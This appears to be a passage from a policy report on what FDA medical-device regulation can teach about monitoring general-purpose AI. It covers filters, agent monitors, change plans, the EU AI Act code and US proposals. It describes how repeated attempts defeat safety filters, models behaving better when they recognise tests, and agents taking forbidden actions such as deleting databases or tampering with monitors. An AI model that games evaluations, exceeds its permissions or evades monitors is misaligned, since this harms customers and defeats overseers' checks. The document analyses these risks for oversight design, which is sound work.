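**Evidence before or after sale.** Innolitics wants the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, can bankrupt a small company and can't predict every failure. Innolitics sells monitoring and testing software, so it would benefit from the change. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of exchange before, in guidance on benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA's refusal of Harrison.ai's petition in September suggests it is still reluctant. Monitoring finds failures only after they have reached patients,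 so the case for the exchange is strongest where errors are mild and show up quickly.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, largely agrees but told MedTech Dive that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Developers would still need hospitals' data on outcomes, and the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

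**Tools for patients.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to presuming that a tool is riskier because patients use it. The Chamber, a business federation, wants a device's place on the grid to depend partly on whether adequate safeguards, such as a qualified human reviewer, stand between an output and a clinical decision. The FDA is concerned that many patient tools have no such reviewer. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots even when companies don't market them for health. But the FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, and general chatbots currently fall outside its remit.

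The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. The FDA already describes directiveness as a continuum, which partly answers the objection. But a continuum makes it harder for companies to predict where their devices will fall, and the Chamber itself asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

The FDA would assess a device's "competency", by analogy with the training of doctors. The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks because it fears that "competency" implies general, human-like ability. The two approaches may differ little in practice, because the FDA would test the finished device against benchmarks chosen for its intended use.

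Device makers differ on how much they need new guidance. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive it would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, considers FDA leadership essential to avoid a patchwork of rules. Model suppliers' own interests are harder to identify because the Chamber drew on combined feedback from suppliers, device makers and health systems. These groups could disagree about who should pay when a model update forces a manufacturer to retest its device.

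## What can device regulation teach the oversight of general-purpose AI?

Device regulation offers a good way to test individual safeguards on a general-purpose AI model, but it helps much less in showing that the whole model is safe. These models can do many kinds of task and include the foundation models behind the generative devices described earlier. Two practices carry over fairly easily: naming the hazard that each monitor guards against, and deciding in advance what happens when it raises an alarm. Proving that a monitor works is harder, mainly because some users will try to defeat it.

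### How general-purpose models differ from devices

FDA reviewers can judge a sepsis score by whether it finds sepsis in the patients it is meant for. But no study could cover everything people ask of a general-purpose model, which might draft a contract, repair a program and answer a question about chest pain. *Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, warns that the FDA assesses products in narrow contexts, so its methods may miss unexpected capabilities and the harms that arise because many other products depend on one model.

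General-purpose AI, like generative devices, often has no agreed reference standard. Even an expert may not be able to tell whether an answer about a toxin was harmful, because the same words could help a student or a poisoner.

The user of an insulin pump normally wants the dose limiter to work, but some users of a general-purpose model want its filters to fail. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and someone tries 100 times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

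1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% over 100 independent attempts and 63% over 1,000. Real attackers probably do better, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. In December 2025 the UK government announced that every system its AI Security Institute had tested could still be bypassed (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But safeguards were improving, and the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

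Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so good results before release may not hold in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Five practices, applied to one model

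Suppose a developer sells a model both as a chat service and as an agent that carries out tasks on customers' computers. Two hazards are that the chat service could help someone make a biological weapon and that the agent could do something a customer did not permit, such as deleting a database.

**Developers could tie each monitor to a named hazard.** A filter on questions and answers could address the first hazard, and a monitor that checks each command could address the second. The FDA did something similar when it matched each risk of the Prenosis sepsis score with specific measures. This helps reviewers notice a hazard that has no monitor, but only if the developer has listed the hazard. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) says it may be intractable to identify in advance every harm that a base model might cause.

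Testers can verify the agent's monitor by inserting forbidden commands into recorded tasks and counting how many it stops. This gives a catch rate much like the dose limiter's. For the filter, a catch rate on a fixed list of requests means less, because attackers will look for requests that are not on the list. The number of hours skilled testers need to defeat the filter is probably a better measure. But while a manufacturer can combine a catch rate with an error rate to estimate the remaining risk, a developer can't estimate it from hours of effort without knowing how many people will spend that long trying.

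**The monitor should be independent of the agent.** The agent must not be able to edit the monitor's code, use its passwords or delete its logs. This is equivalent to segregation under IEC 62304, but harder to achieve when the agent's job is to write and run software. The monitor also needs different weaknesses from the agent, for the same reason that a dose limiter needs its own sensor. A developer could use another company's model as the monitor, but might then have to send its customers' confidential data to that company.

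The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four responsibilities that developers must assign under the code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Giving these to different people also supports independence, because it makes it harder for a product team to approve its own safeguards.

**Regulators and developers should agree in advance which changes are allowed.** A device manufacturer can promise that retraining will leave the intended use unchanged. A general-purpose developer can't promise this so easily, because training a model to write better code may also make it better at finding security flaws. A change plan would therefore have to limit what the new model can do as well as how the developer trains it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document and share planned and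 foreseeable modifications. That would be a useful start, but a regulator would still have to decide which changes to allow.

**Developers should specify the response to an alarm.** The number of alarms limits what people can do about each one. Suppose the chat service handles ten million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing each for two minutes would take more than 330 hours. The developer would have to block most flagged answers automatically and reserve human review for the worst cases, such as users who trigger the filter repeatedly.

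Stopping the agent can cause harm too. If the monitor halts it halfway through moving a company's records between two systems, the records may be unusable in both. Like an anaesthesia controller, the agent needs a fallback that leaves its work in a safe condition, and a person who can take over.

### A change plan for a general-purpose model

The developer could write a plan for the agent along the lines of a predetermined change control plan. The figures here are illustrative.

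| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain on new data, adjust which requests the model refuses, move the monitor's alarm threshold within a tested range |
| Changes that need a new review | Add tools such as payments, let the agent work unattended for longer, replace the model behind the monitor, publish the agent's weights (the numbers that define a model) |
| Capability limit | Seek a new review if the retrained model reaches a higher danger level for any named hazard |
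| Tests before release | Forbidden actions in fewer than 1.5% of test tasks designed to tempt the agent; more than 95% of inserted forbidden actions stopped; no general bypass found by outside experts in 40 hours |
| Release | 1% of tasks at first, then 10%, then all |
| Monitoring threshold | Roll back if forbidden actions that pass the monitor rise from the usual 10 per 100,000 tasks to 20 |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version and its monitor ready to run |

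In testing, the retrained agent takes a forbidden action in 27 of 3,000 tempting tasks, or 0.9%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 1.3%, so the agent passes. The monitor stops 970 of 1,000 inserted actions, or 97%, with an interval of about 95.7% to 97.9%, so it passes too. The outside experts find no general bypass, and the developer releases the new version for 1% of tasks.

The first result depends on the agent behaving normally during the test. If it recognised half the tasks as tests and behaved perfectly on those, its real rate would be about 1.8%, which is over the limit. A larger test wouldn't reveal this, because the extra tasks would have the same flaw. The developer could build test tasks from real customers' work to make them harder to recognise, and compare the results with the agent's behaviour after release.

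That comparison takes a lot of work. By the formula used earlier for sensitivity, the developer needs to check about 80,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a day, the 1% release provides enough on the first day. But at five minutes a task, checking 80,000 takes about 6,700 hours, a week's work for nearly 170 people. Hospitals have to wait for enough patients and diagnoses, whereas this developer would lack enough people to judge the cases. A second model could do most of the checking, but it might miss the same actions as the monitor.

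Customers' reports would help with failures that a company soon notices, such as the loss of its database, but the company may never notice that the agent copied a confidential file.

Rollback won't help if attackers have found a bypass that also works on the previous version. The developer then needs another response, such as switching off a tool or restricting it to verified customers. Rollback also can't restore a deleted database, so the plan should require backups before the agent makes changes it can't reverse. If the developer has published the weights, the plan can't withdraw the copies that other people hold.

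A developer could put such a plan in its safety framework, the document describing how it manages severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already has places for monitoring methods and updates to model reports. But the FDA reviews the plan for a device and can refuse it, an outside check that is missing when a developer approves its own plan.

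### What the AI Act and its code require

The EU comes closest to supplying such a reviewer. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about five to 15 companies would be covered.

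The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The code's examples of safety measures include runtime monitoring, which it describes as "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable can add a filter and assess the risk again, so a filter can determine whether a model is released. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as manufacturers do under ISO 14971. But they must define their risk levels at least partly by what the model can do, so a filter may make a dangerous model acceptable without moving it to a lower level. Similarly,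 the dosing model stays in class C although its limiter reduces the estimated risk.

The code asks for several kinds of proof:

- Safeguards must be robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks.
- The company must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.
- It must add a safety margin in case someone circumvents, disables or subverts a safeguard.
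- It must describe each safeguard's limitations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- It must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

The last item could serve as a monitoring threshold if the company made it measurable. The code doesn't set a minimum catch rate or specify how many hours a filter must withstand attack. It also lets companies describe a risk in words, such as "moderate". Without numbers for either the risk or the safety margin, it would be hard to check whether the margin is large enough.

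A company may start with limited access and expand it if performance monitoring gives good results. The suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. These methods can reveal new kinds of harm, but most can't measure how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

The code is stricter than device regulation about outside testing. Signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, so the evaluators can test a model and its filter separately. The FDA has no comparable general requirement for devices on the market. The code also requires each company to report whether it uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which could alert the AI Office to monitors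 that share weaknesses with the models they check.

Only since 2 August 2026 has the Commission been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office's ability to check a company's claims about its monitors will depend heavily on staff, and the experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in its safety unit.

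### Developers' frameworks and US proposals

Many developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code. These frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. They credit monitors in much the same way as the code does, because a company may release a dangerous model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The company itself chooses and runs the test, and decides whether the result is good enough.

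California has made these promises more binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that skips the monitoring it promised could break the law, as could a device manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan. But no California agency has to approve the framework first, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

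At federal level, proposals range from voluntary review to outright bans:

| Proposal | Who would check the model | Role of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, reported in July 2026 | Government, before release, on a voluntary basis | Unclear |
| Industry regulator modelled on FINRA | A body that supervises its own industry | Depends on its rules |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Independent examiners inside companies | Could be one of the required safeguards |
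| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers, before use or deployment | Not part of the published summary |

Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how the review process would work and whether it would really be voluntary. FINRA, the model for the second proposal, is an industry-funded body that supervises US brokers under government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July 2026 that such a regulator's success would depend on design choices still to be made. Industry funding could pay for expert staff, but it could also give the supervised companies influence over the rules.

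*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to device regulation. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level, following the example of nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. A monitor would probably meet one of the requirements at a model's hazard level but wouldn't lower that level. Permanent examiners could watch how a company responds to alarms, which a single test before release can't show.

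The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing and ban the most dangerous systems. By contrast, a draft bill from Anthropic would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Monitoring would be very important under Anthropic's bill because the government would need convincing evidence of danger before it could act. A gradual rise in smaller harms would probably not justify action.

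### Should AI have an FDA?

The main argument for FDA-style approval is that it makes companies prove their products are safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for such a system in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said drug companies must convince the FDA before they can sell a new drug, which costs them around a billion dollars, and that the requirement for AI should be at least as demanding (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

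The Ada Lovelace Institute makes the case in more detail, drawing on interviews with 20 experts. It compares foundation models with class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk group, and finds the models at least as complex and more novel. It recommends requiring approval for the models themselves and, in high-risk areas, separate approval for products built on them. Andrew Strait of the same institute, quoted in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". Requiring approval also helps regulators get information, because a company that can't sell without approval has a reason to explain its technology. A regulator that acts only after an accident must extract that information from a company that may be facing penalties.

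Critics doubt that a base model is the right thing to approve. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's approach fits best when a product has a specific use, because a regulator can then test whether it is safe and effective for that use. For base models, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. It still wants developers to document base models and their training data, because reviewers of the finished products need that information.

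Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell reach a similar view in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think FDA-style approval fits AI poorly in several ways: the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many companies shape a model between training and use. They don't rule out approval, and they expect better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these problems.

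Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry, and asks who would set the criteria for a safe model and who would decide whether a model meets them. Existing laws cover the medical uses of a model, since the FDA can review a device built on it. They work less well for a hazard such as weapons development, where the harm may come from a chat service that belongs to no regulated industry. The case for requiring the model itself to pass a review is therefore strongest for a short list of severe hazards, and weak for the ordinary errors that a hospital or bank regulator could assess in context.

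Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that if a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, giving the regulator more information does not restore oversight. This problem would affect any gate. Rost nevertheless rates the FDA's accountability for AI devices as strong, citing its public summaries, adverse event database and power to order recalls. That rating seems generous, because the database captures gradual declines in performance poorly.

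### Weaknesses that AI regulation should not copy

Advocates of FDA-style oversight for general-purpose AI describe a stricter process than the one most medical AI goes through. The Ada Lovelace Institute bases its proposal on class III devices, but most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market. If AI developers could also win clearance by comparing each model with an earlier one, each might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the increases could add up to a large one.

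The EU code already has a shortcut of this kind. A company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model has to meet criteria of its own, which limits the danger, but the AI Office should check that companies don't keep moving to newer and riskier reference models.

Evidence gathered after sale can also arrive too late. Surveillance of a skin cancer device may take years. An AI developer could replace a general-purpose model several times in that period, so a study of the original would provide little evidence about the version in use. Any required monitoring would have to continue across versions and produce results within weeks.

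Device regulators rely on reports of harm, which is another weakness that AI oversight should avoid. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that AI companies also disclose near misses, and suggests an ombudsman to record complaints. For the agent, near misses would include forbidden commands that the monitor stopped. A rise in near misses could mean that the model had become worse, and could show this before any customer was harmed. But it could also mean that the monitor had improved, so companies would also have to report the monitor's catch rate.

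The FDA's public summaries can leave out monitoring altogether, which makes the monitors harder to check. An AI regulator could publish each monitor's purpose, test results and alarm thresholds in general terms, while withholding details that would help attackers.

Approval is also expensive, which favours large companies, and the FDA sometimes depends on industry for expertise. Both problems could be worse for general-purpose AI, where a few companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users, and charging larger developers fees to help pay for independent experts. But some hazards depend little on the number of users, because one person could misuse a capable model from a company with few customers.
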